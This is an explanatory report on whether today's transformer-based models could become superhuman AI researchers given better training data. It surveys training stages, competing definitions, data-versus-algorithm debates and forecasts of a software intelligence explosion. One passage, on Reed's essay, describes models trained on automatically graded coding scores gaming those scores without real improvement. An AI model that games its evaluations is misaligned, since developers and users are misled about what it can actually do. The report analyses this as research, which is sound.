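# Can Current AI Architectures Become Superhuman AI Researchers With the Right Training Data?

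## What the question asks

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Companies that build language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use them for parts of this work, especially programming. Researchers disagree about how far today's networks can go. Some think existing designs could do AI research better than any human if developers trained them on the right data. Others doubt that anyone can produce such data in time, or think machines will need a different way of learning. Forecasters care about the answer because an AI that does AI research could speed up the development of its own successors.

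The "design" in this dispute is the architecture, meaning which layers a network has, how they connect and what calculation each one performs. Those calculations use the weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is part of the training recipe, which covers every choice except the data and the amount of computing power. The recipe also includes the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the weights' starting values and the schedule on which the adjustments shrink.

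### From raw text to a working model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training software works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the tokens the model is trained to predict.

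Most companies don't publish the details of their training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models, so they can give real numbers for the stages of training. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with a large collection of academic PDFs added. They removed duplicates and repeated the better documents. Choices like these set the data distribution, which is the range of examples and tasks a model trains on and how often each kind occurs.

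Mid-training comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question-answering, with some worked reasoning and instructions. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents then enabled the model to handle longer inputs.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, measures what mid-training adds. NVIDIA gave the same later training to two versions of its model, only one of which had gone through mid-training on software-engineering material. It then tested both under several harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and edit files. The two versions scored about the same under the harness NVIDIA normally uses. The mid-trained version did better under each of five others, by an average of 8.6 points on a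 test of repairing real software and 6.8 points on a test of command-line work.

Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations. They collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The Olmo team used synthetic data (examples produced by AI models) with long chains of reasoning before each answer. They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, teaching it to favor the better answer in each pair.

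The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by attempting tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that supply them, describe the standard arrangement. The model gets a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and makes an attempt, called a rollout. A verifier, which may be a program, a rubric or another model, scores the rollout, and training then makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. In one common task, the model gets a software project with a bug and a set of failing tests, and it succeeds if the tests pass after its changes. The industry uses "task" and "environment" loosely, so in what follows "RL environment" means the workspace together with the task and the means of scoring it.

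Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage took 47 of those days, and fine-tuning and RL took the other nine. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Leading commercial models are far larger, and their split between stages may well differ.

### What has stayed fixed

Nearly all of these models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. In an attention layer, each token draws information from the tokens before it, weighted by a learned measure of relevance. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Many recent models replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of many parallel sub-networks and a small router that picks a few of them for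 each token. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

DeepSeek kept the transformer and the mixture of experts from its previous generation and changed much else. Its engineers compressed the record of earlier tokens used by attention, rebuilt the connections between layers and switched to a different optimizer. At an input length of one million tokens, the new model needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed, and a tenth of the memory for that record. The company's next design, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), changes attention again and splits the network into an encoder and a decoder, but it is still a mixture-of-experts transformer that generates one token at a time. NVIDIA's Nemotron models depart further from the standard transformer by combining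 attention with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The term "current architectures" therefore has no sharp boundary, and many of the recent changes are meant to reduce the computation and memory that long inputs require.

Developers have changed the later stages of training more freely. DeepSeek now trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each by fine-tuning and then RL. It then merges them by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In DeepSeek's version, a single student model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. NVIDIA added a similar step in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one for a fully open model.

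Another constant is that a model's weights usually stay frozen once it is in use. A user can supply new information in the input, up to a million tokens in DeepSeek's case, but the model can use it only while it remains there. DeepSeek lists online learning, in which a model would keep learning during use, among the approaches it hopes to explore later.

### What would count as a superhuman AI researcher

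The term "superhuman AI researcher" comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the best person in the field across the whole job and finishes research tasks 30 times faster than a company's best people. The system must also cost so little to run that the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.

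Kokotajlo and Lifland divide an AI researcher's job into implementing experiments, which means writing the code and starting and monitoring the runs, and selecting experiments, which includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. They call an AI that excels only at implementation a superhuman coder. Selecting experiments requires research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. They expect taste to be harder to automate than coding, because code is abundant and a machine can check whether it works.

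Eight months later, the AI Futures Project loosened the definition. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a superhuman AI researcher to automate AI research fully, with taste that matches the top human researcher's. The system no longer needs 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers, and only has to be as productive as the company's best researchers. This report uses the short definition from *Takeoff Forecast*, which requires a system to do the whole job of the best human researchers, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

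Tom Davidson uses a weaker milestone, AI-human parity, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought. A company reaches parity when its AIs, working without any human researchers, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would make without any AI developed after 2020. This milestone is easier to reach because it compares whole workforces. A company could reach it with a very large number of fast, well-read systems, even if none of them had the judgement of its best scientist. Davidson expects AIs at parity to far outdo people in number, speed and knowledge, but still to need much more data than a person does to learn a new skill.

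An AI that meets the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher would also pass Davidson's test, but an AI workforce at parity might not meet that definition. Evidence that AI is close to parity therefore doesn't settle whether it can become superhuman. Neither definition depends on how the AI gained its abilities, so a system built on some new principle would qualify as readily as a transformer trained on better data.

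### Three questions, three answers

Debates about data often conflate three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Did past progress in AI come from better architectures, better data or more computing power? Is there a data distribution that would turn a current architecture into a superhuman AI researcher? If so, could anyone obtain that data at an acceptable cost?

The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older architecture that read text one step at a time. Someone can credit that change with a large share of past progress and still hold that the transformer is good enough for everything that remains. On that view, data is what current systems lack.

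History can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose most past gains came from better data, which developers got by filtering the web. Filtering discards poor pages, which raises the average quality towards that of the best human writing but cannot raise it further. Forethought makes this point about all methods that extract quality from human work. Such a method could have driven years of progress and still add little once AI must outdo the people whose work it learned from.

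The second and third questions differ mostly because of money and time. In one possible environment, the model would propose a change to the training recipe, a full training run would test it, and the score would be the quality of the resulting model. Many such tasks might teach the model the judgement that top researchers have. But Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success per task in 64 or 128 rollouts, because otherwise the model would learn too little from it. At Olmo 3's price, 64 rollouts of one task would cost $176 million. Smaller trial runs would cost less, but they would reward only ideas whose benefits already show at small scale.

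The answer to the second question may also be no. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what would separate the first superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 55% chance that its training environments had failed to teach the remaining skills, and a 15% chance that there was no real gap. The other 30% went to a scientific obstacle, such as an architecture and RL method that need too much data or can learn only from tasks with a definite right answer. Building more environments of the usual kind would not remove such an obstacle. The two forecasters, who know the field well, describe these percentages as intuitions, but they do treat missing data and unsuitable learning methods as separate problems.

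### What kind of data is missing

"More data" can mean several things, and Forethought's essay sorts them with a scheme that Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means a laboratory has the right kind of data but needs more of it. In some existing environments, a model must train a small network to a set standard as quickly as possible. If a few hundred such environments helped and the laboratory wanted a hundred thousand at the same difficulty, quantity would be the problem.

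Quality is how well the data demonstrates the skills it covers. Suppose a capable student and a leading scientist each record themselves designing a machine-learning experiment, step by step. A model could learn experimental design from either recording, but it would learn better from the scientist's. A collection full of student recordings would lack quality however large it was.

Coverage is the third kind, and it bears most directly on research. The data contains few or no examples of the skill, so adding more of the same data would not help. Davidson observes that code is abundant while little data demonstrates research taste. Published papers give limited help because they usually present the experiments that worked and leave out the ideas the group dropped and why. He writes that if skills learned through RL transfer poorly between kinds of tasks, laboratories may have to build data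 for most parts of the research workflow. They could record researchers' screens or build environments that together cover the full range of AI research tasks.

### Where reinforcement learning belongs

The question depends on separating data from algorithms, which is hard to do with RL. OpenAI's o1, which began the current wave of RL on mathematics and coding problems, can be described as either a new algorithm or a new source of data. It is an algorithm because it relies on a procedure for changing weights in response to scores. It is also a source of data because the model writes many attempts, a verifier marks the good ones, and the model learns from this new text. In the simplest version of the method, developers fine-tune the model on only the successful attempts, so the learning step is ordinary imitation and only the examples are new.

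In practice, laboratories don't keep training data and algorithms strictly separate. Barber and Denain found that developers take successful rollouts from RL and use them in the mid-training of other models, so text that an algorithm produces while training one model becomes part of the training corpus for another.

Analysts have sorted these cases in incompatible ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland list "more sophisticated training environments" as algorithmic progress, next to better architectures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts spending on environments as spending on data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, classes RL itself as an algorithmic change that is hard to measure as an efficiency gain, and classes expert-written examples and distillation as data. The AI Futures Project's later model avoids the choice by assuming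 that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Lifland concedes that data could hold back progress more or less than this assumption implies.

Whether we label parts of reinforcement learning (RL) as data or algorithms can decide the argument in advance. If everything RL achieves counts as data, almost any future advance in learning from practice would seem to prove that data was the missing piece. But it would be absurd to count environments as algorithms, because a laboratory that bought ten thousand new coding tasks would then have made an algorithmic discovery.

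From here on, RL methods (the rules that turn scores into changes in the weights) count as algorithms, and tasks, their verifiers and scored attempts count as data. For example, a laboratory improves its data when it runs its old method on new tasks, and improves its algorithm when its model learns the same skill from the same tasks with a tenth of the attempts. Distillation involves both, because the specialists' outputs are data and the rule that trains the student to match them is an algorithm.

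## The view that current architectures suffice and data is what is missing

With tasks, verifiers and scored attempts counted as data, the case for today's architectures runs as follows:

1. Neural networks learn what developers train them on, given enough good examples.
2. Architectures have changed little in recent years while models' abilities have risen greatly, so most of the rise came from elsewhere, above all from data and computing power.
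3. AI research happens on computers, and software can check many of its results, so developers can make the data for it.
4. The work that remains before a superhuman AI researcher is therefore mostly the making of data and environments.

Supporters differ over how much of this they accept. Some agree that data is the bottleneck and still expect full automation to take decades.

### Gaps in ability and gaps in data

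Leandro von Werra, a machine-learning researcher, defends the first premise in his essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. "If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now," he writes. Early language models could write recipes and summarize news articles but could hardly program or do mathematics. He attributes this to the web, where recipes are everywhere and good worked mathematics is sparse. Models became good at coding once developers drew on the public record of software projects, which includes 28 million repositories, over a billion saved changes a year, and the discussions around them. For mathematics, developers searched the web for university exercises and added synthetic data. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math team gathered up to a trillion tokens this way.

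Models' progress in coding can be explained just as well by how easily code can be checked. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said models had improved most at software engineering partly because a machine can check the work by running the code and its tests. Because code is both abundant and checkable, this progress doesn't show which property mattered more. The distinction matters for AI research because, as von Werra and Davidson both point out, published papers leave out most of the research process. Research will be hard to teach if models need records of that process, but it may be much easier if they only need a way of scoring their attempts.

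Distillation gives more direct evidence. DeepSeek used a complicated RL procedure to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's written reasoning, and they learned to reason in the same way from this data alone, with no change to their architecture. But R1 had to acquire the ability before the smaller models could copy it, and a superhuman researcher would have no better researcher to copy. So distillation shows that an ordinary network can learn a skill once the right examples exist, but not that current methods can produce those examples.

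### Similar designs, better models

To support the second premise, some practitioners compare Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) with Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025). The two have nearly the same architecture, yet Qwen3 does far better on standard tests. These practitioners mostly credit its training data, which is larger and contains much more mathematics, code and exam-style questions. They liken Qwen3 to a child coached from birth for one exam and Llama 2 to an equally gifted child with no schooling. The tests may miss much of what Llama 2 learned, and it may well recall old forum posts better than Qwen3 does.

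This argument draws on experience of training models, and its comparison isn't controlled. Qwen3 was trained on more text, which takes more computing power, and its developers could also use two more years of training methods. A fair test would train four models with the same amount of computing power, one for each combination of old or new training recipe and old or new dataset. The exam analogy also raises a doubt about what the better data achieved. Developers use benchmarks to find gaps and then make data to fill them, so a model can learn the format of a test along with the skill. Von Werra thinks this is why some models score well and then disappoint their users.

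Two open models also don't show what is inside the leading closed ones. Patel makes an indirect argument about those in his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, citing an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can copy a closed model's data by collecting its answers, but they can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. If those tricks drove most progress, he reasons, catching up would be harder. The short lag is some evidence that data matters more, but competitors also read published research, hire each other's staff and buy more computing power, which could also explain it.

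Whether architectures have "changed little" is also a matter of degree. Training a model on long tasks produces very long rollouts, and DeepSeek's redesigned attention greatly reduced the computation needed to process inputs of a million tokens. The architecture therefore partly determines which data a laboratory can practically train on.

Someone can credit data for past progress without expecting short timelines. Laboratories pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write out examples of their work, and some people who think these examples explain recent gains find that discouraging. If a model needs experts to demonstrate each skill, it probably lacks whatever lets people learn new skills on their own, and producing examples for every skill would be slow and expensive.

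### Teaching every task, or enough tasks

Douglas takes the same facts as grounds for optimism. He told Patel that today's algorithms could take over office jobs, given enough of the right kinds of data. He thinks this would hold even if algorithmic progress stopped, and Bricken added that it would hold even if developers had to teach the model each task separately. In science, Douglas expects superhuman performance eventually in fields where a model can get feedback on its attempts. He cites as precedent DeepMind's programs for Go and chess, which used RL to surpass human players. But those programs always got a signal to learn from, because every game of Go ends with a winner, while a model attempting a research problem may fail every time and learn nothing.

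Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects models to need much less task-by-task training. In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why companies build training environments for particular office programs if models will soon learn on the job. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said it builds environments to help its models generalize, not to teach them every possible skill. He compared RL today with pretraining in its early years. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text and generalized poorly. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices so that it roughly followed the trend. He expects RL to produce similar generalization as it spreads from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

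Amodei has held since 2017 that only seven things matter much for progress, and none of them is a particular architecture. They are computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two items about numerical stability.

Mechanize, a start-up, makes a similar argument about generalization. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) concede that today's learning algorithms are much less efficient than the brain and that RL produces models that do poorly outside the tasks they practiced. They call the second weakness "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They argue that training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would have failed with any amount of computing power, and they think agents now face the same shortage of data. They propose training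 a model first on recordings of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from RL, and then in environments far richer than today's.

The company has an interest in this conclusion. Mechanize sells RL environments to AI laboratories, and its investors include both Patel and Douglas.

Its founders have also estimated how much practice such a program would take. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) starts from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work. If a laboratory used a thousand times as much computing power for RL, matching the amount used to pretrain a leading model, and repeated each task about as often as DeepSeek did, it would need enough tasks to occupy a person for roughly 6,000 years. The founders round this to 10,000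 years because their assumptions are so uncertain.

To get that many, they suggest "replication training", in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Its program can be scored automatically against the original, although engineers still have to write thorough tests. The exercise should teach a model to follow long instructions exactly, notice its mistakes and keep working on tasks that would take a person months. It wouldn't teach a model to decide what is worth building, and the three founders doubt it will be the last new training paradigm needed before full automation.

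Von Werra treats data as the bottleneck, while Amodei lists it alongside computing power. Their disagreement about generalization matters more for AI research. Von Werra sees no notable signs that models generalize to new tasks. If he is right, a model could learn to do superhuman research only from examples of it, which no human can supply. A broad enough collection of ordinary research tasks might work if models generalize as Amodei thinks.

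### Why inefficient learning can still pay

Even if models learn far less from each example than people do, training them may be worth the money. A company pays once to teach a model a skill, and every copy of the model has it. In his essay, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person could work on only one project at a time, whereas a company can spread the same cost over billions of sessions with a model.

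The cost per use is

$$c = \frac{F}{N} + v$$

where F is the one-off cost of teaching the skill, N is the number of times anyone uses it, and v is the cost of each use. Take the job of finding out why a training run failed, with invented numbers. Teaching a person costs $100,000. The person then does the job 10,000 times over a career, for $100 in wages each time, which comes to $110 per diagnosis. Teaching a model costs $50 million, 500 times as much, and each use costs $2. Over ten million uses the model costs $7 per diagnosis. Over 100,000 uses it costs $502. The two break even at about 463,000 uses, assuming they do the job equally well.

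This explains why a laboratory might be willing to pay for very wasteful training, and it bears on whether anyone can obtain the data at an acceptable cost. It doesn't show that the data would work, because the example assumes that spending $50 million produces the skill.

The argument also applies better to some parts of research than to others. Laboratories start training runs, read logs and fix bugs all the time, so they can spread the cost of teaching those skills over many uses. A new scientific question comes up only once, though answering it might still be worth the whole $50 million, since a discovery that made training much cheaper could save a large company more than that. But the laboratory would have to know what to train the model on before it had made the discovery, so for original work it must rely on generalization from other tasks, whatever its budget. Patel sees the same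 limit in ordinary jobs. He thinks software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

In Forethought's essay, Davidson agrees that automating the whole economy with today's algorithms would take a huge amount of data, but he argues that companies need to automate only AI research this way. The automated researchers would then find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, and companies could gather enough data for other jobs in a few months. Current architectures would still have to suffice for AI research, including the original work for which no one can prepare practice tasks in advance.

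### Making data for AI research

Practice tasks are easier to build for AI research than for a field like biology, because AI experiments run on computers and produce a numerical result, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described a set of such tasks to Patel in 2026. In one, a model gets a small amount of computing power, such as eight NVIDIA H100 processors, and has to train a network about the size of GPT-2 as well as it can. Other tasks would have it train image classifiers or video generators, or implement a particular idea for a better algorithm. Each task fits in a sealed workspace, and software can score the result.

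Greenblatt thinks machine learning suits this kind of training better than mathematics in some respects. Someone trying to reach a given loss in half the time can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Improvements in machine learning also tend to combine without interfering with one another. He expects the transfer of skills from small tasks to real research to be fairly good, "but not amazing", and puts full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031.

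Patel objected that some advances are new ways of thinking about a problem. Around 2020, for example, researchers worked out scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. The idea proved useful in larger models, but testing its value takes much longer and costs much more than testing whether a small network trains faster. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. In his view, AI systems mainly lack intuition about which experiments and training approaches will work. He suggested that researchers could probably have used RL to teach GPT-3 some reasoning if they had got enough small technical details right.

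His reply makes deep new concepts less important and research taste more important, but data on research taste is especially scarce. He judges that today's systems can match mediocre machine-learning researchers, and he adds that mediocre researchers aren't much help. Thousands of small training tasks would surely teach a model something about what makes small networks train well. It is unclear whether that would generalize to good judgement about large and unusual experiments, and the fact that small tasks are easy to score doesn't settle the question.

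### From past gains to future ones

Even if data drove most of the progress so far, it may not drive the rest, because developers began where examples were plentiful or answers were easy to check. Von Werra himself says that what remains is the hard part, where data is "sparse, private, or impossible to verify". A method's success on coding and competition mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that it will work on problems where examples are scarce and answers are hard to check.

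Amodei is far more confident but has the same doubt. He puts about 90% on AI matching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Apart from wars and other disruptions, he is uncertain only about work that is hard to verify, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery. He is almost certain that models will learn to do this work too, because he already sees skills carry over from checkable tasks to other tasks.

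Some gains also depended on a method that could make use of the data. Von Werra gives an example while arguing for the importance of data. Developers want a model to admit when it doesn't know something. If they fine-tune it on someone else's examples of admitting ignorance, it learns to refuse certain kinds of questions at a certain rate, because no outside dataset can reflect what this particular model knows. More demonstrations wouldn't solve the problem, but RL might, because it scores the model's own answers. The example shows that a model can seem to lack data when the training method is at fault, though it doesn't prove that another new method is needed, since RL already exists.

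Better data need not cause a sudden jump in progress either. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that companies had been improving their RL environments all along, and that this work already accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Further improvements would then continue the trend without speeding it up, contrary to the view that RL had so far used poor environments and that good ones would make progress much faster. The essay counts perhaps two breaks in the trend over about 20 years: the start of large-scale deep learning in 2012 and possibly the scaling up of generative pretraining from GPT-1 onward. Both used large datasets but also changed how researchers trained their models.

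Mechanize's founders build training environments because they think data is the bottleneck, yet Erdil and colleagues expect the full automation of software engineering to come surprisingly late, after AI has taken over much other office work. A software engineer has to interpret vague requests, plan, coordinate with other teams and avoid decisions that cause trouble years later, and nobody yet has a good way to score those skills automatically. Patel titled the opening section of his 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu "AGI will take another 3 decades".

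## The view that data will run short, and the reply that AI can make its own

Someone can agree that data is what current systems lack and still doubt that anyone will supply it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies this doubt to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, assumes for the sake of argument that AI has taken over AI research. He argues that the automated researchers, shut inside a data center, would not then quickly produce an AI that could cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

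### Why Reed expects a slow path to superintelligence

Reed first claims that AI systems become good at what they get to practice. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, which suggests to him that their abilities depend on their training data rather than on some underlying general intelligence. He also cites Mechanize's account that one engineer spends a week building an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model. If RL generalized well, he thinks, AI companies would have shown it after more than a year of heavy investment, and he considers Amodei's comparison with the early years of pretraining a weak analogy. This part of his case is suggestive at best, because the time it takes to build an environment doesn't show how far its effects spread, and companies publish little about what their training achieves.

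Reed also claims that AI companies don't have the problems their models would need to practice on. He doubts, for example, that any of them has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. A common answer is that better algorithms will make models more sample-efficient, so they will need less data to reach a given level of skill. Reed replies that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, and that greater efficiency can't help a model learn without any data.

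Code is the exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. For most other jobs, the web has descriptions, commentary and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, referring to a round of start-up funding. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Anthropic's model Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

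Reed guesses that without the web, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor. He thinks most occupations today are in the position programming would have been in. Barnett and colleagues' 10,000 years of practice for RL comes to about 88 million hours, less than a hundredth of Reed's figure. Their estimate assumes a model that has already learned from the web, which helps explain the gap. Both figures are guesses, but they show how much the amount of training needed depends on whether useful text already exists.

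Reed gives two reasons why simulation wouldn't solve the problem. The first is that an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a job without access to the job. He cites a finding that human software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. An AI trained to raise such scores would be subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its scores would rise but its real ability might not, which is where the essay gets its title.

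His other reason comes from economics, and he is less sure of it. Following Friedrich Hayek, he argues that customers' preferences become known only through what they choose to buy. No simulator, however intelligent, could contain this information, because nobody has it until a product reaches the market. Reed compares the isolated AI to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning alone, and his plans fail within minutes once he plays against other people.

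He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until companies have deployed AI throughout the economy and collected data from it. A company could instead rebuild parts of the economy itself, for instance by opening factories where workers wear cameras, but that would also take years and a lot of money.

Very little of this applies to AI research. Reed makes an exception for coding and notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer there. An AI company can test whether its model is good at AI research by using it in the company's own research.

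### What he says about AI research

Reed also says a shortage of data will slow the automation of AI research itself, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer. The work involves many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of the know-how exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run yet.

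In Reed's example, every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would wear a camera, narrate their work and answer the AI's questions. He thinks that collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to the process. He adds that even a very good automated researcher would probably be poor at inventing new paradigms.

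Chip-making is a strange test for this claim, because a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't have to make chips. It also wouldn't have to run a company for decades, another skill that came up in the discussion. The know-how that matters most belongs to AI companies' staff. The companies can record them, question them and pay them to build environments, although much of what a good researcher knows may never show up in a recording.

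Studies that nobody has run are a harder problem, because no company can buy their results. If judging a new training method requires the results of a hundred large training runs, someone has to pay for those runs. But human researchers lack those results too, and they still develop some research taste from the few large runs they have seen. Missing studies would therefore hold AI back more than people only if AI needs many more results than they do to reach the same judgement.

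Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they use about 20% of their computing power to generate data. This spending shows that they expect to benefit, but money may not buy every kind of data they need.

### A megaproject for data

In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue argues that they should spend far more. He agrees with Reed that many domains lack data and that better algorithms can't replace records that don't exist, but he is much more hopeful about today's methods. He thinks pretraining and RL, with more computing power and minimal algorithmic progress, are enough to automate most knowledge work. The speed of automation would then depend on how quickly people can collect data about that work.

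DePue describes the internet as a one-time subsidy to AI and estimates that it holds about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. That is roughly 50 times what Ettinger and colleagues used to pretrain Olmo 3, but leading companies train on more than they did, and people don't write good new text fast enough to keep up. Difficult RL tasks are also running out. The remaining data is in private archives, inside companies, or in the tacit knowledge he calls the "dark matter" of the internet.

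He estimates that AI developers spend about $7 billion a year with data vendors and expects this to pass $100 billion by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. His proposal's name alludes to Stargate, the project to build huge data centers for AI. He would start by taking a census of existing data and forecasting what models will still do badly in 2030, then work backward to decide what to collect now. Laboratories could license archives, buy whole companies for their records, persuade others to stop deleting files, or run businesses at a loss for the data they produce. He has promised a fuller plan.

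He expects the last pieces of data to be worth more than the earlier ones, because a system that does 99% of a job still needs a person until it learns the rest. In AI research, a laboratory might rationally pay an enormous price for data on some obscure part of the process if that were the only part that still needed people.

DePue also says that models would be as good at accounting as at software if they had the same quantity and range of data. Nobody has tested this, and code also has the advantage that software can check it. He bases his spending forecast on the view that data matters as much as computing power and so should attract similar budgets. That would give laboratories a reason to want the data, but it doesn't guarantee that sellers will have it.

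### How much Davidson concedes to Reed

Davidson's essay came out in September 2026, four months after Reed's, and covers most of the same points. He divides the future into three periods. In the first, AI catches up with people at AI research. In the second, a "software intelligence explosion", AI improves AI software faster and faster while computing power stays roughly constant. In the third, AI spreads through the economy.

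Davidson grants that trained networks transfer their skills poorly to new tasks; a network trained on chess can't play Go, for example. But the learning algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games, and the transformer, which Google designed for language, also works for images, audio and robot control. He therefore expects that the efficient learning algorithm found by automated researchers would work on jobs it was never tested on.

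This changes the answer to Reed's point about missing data. Davidson claims only that AI could learn a job from as much data as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would capture more than 300 years of experience in four months. Founders learn to raise money without studying a vast archive of other founders' negotiations, so the lack of such an archive would stop only AI that learns as inefficiently as today's models.

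Reed anticipated part of this answer, and doubts that researchers in a data center could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a diverse set of real problems. Forethought's essay proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, such as specialist accounting software or a government computer system, and revising it until it transfers. Davidson notes that human learning evolved for life on the savanna without any such testing, yet also works for mathematics. The proposal reasonably answers Reed's doubt about choosing an algorithm. It doesn't supply the market knowledge in his Hayekian argument, but a person entering a new market also lacks that knowledge and learns it after arriving.

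Companies might also refuse to share their data. Business customers today favor AI suppliers who promise never to train on it. Davidson expects AI companies to overcome this either by paying more than the data's owner could ever earn from it or by training a model that only the owner may use. He admits that employees may resist and that the law may cause delays. He also describes a case in which three firms would profit if they all sold, but any one of them could gain more by holding out while the other two sell. He still guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

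Both men therefore expect AI to learn from the real economy eventually, but they disagree about whether this will take months or many years. Davidson's shorter estimate depends on a software intelligence explosion that has already produced the efficient learner, and he identifies two ways data could slow that explosion.

### The human-quality ceiling

Forecasts of an explosion usually assume that AI software will keep improving at roughly its past rate. Davidson thinks a large part of that improvement may really have come from better data. If better data becomes harder to get just as the explosion starts, progress will be slower than the forecasts predict.

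He defines the human-quality ceiling as roughly the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. Below the ceiling, developers can extract quality that already exists by filtering the web or hiring specialists. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models. Mechanize proposes environments in which a model must reproduce an existing program, and these draw on the skill of the people who wrote the program.

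A model can't surpass the best existing work by copying it, so people or AI systems have to construct new training data. A model could think about a problem for a long time, reach a better answer than it could give quickly, and train on that answer until it can quickly give one as good. The improved model could then repeat the process from a higher starting point. This method, called iterated distillation and amplification, uses a lot of computing power. Training environments would also have to change, from tasks such as copying good software to tasks that teach a model to write better software than any that exists.

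Davidson thinks progress above the ceiling will be harder but possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An expert can set a problem they can't solve and still recognize a correct solution. Some environments already work this way, and their successful rollouts are better than any human demonstration.

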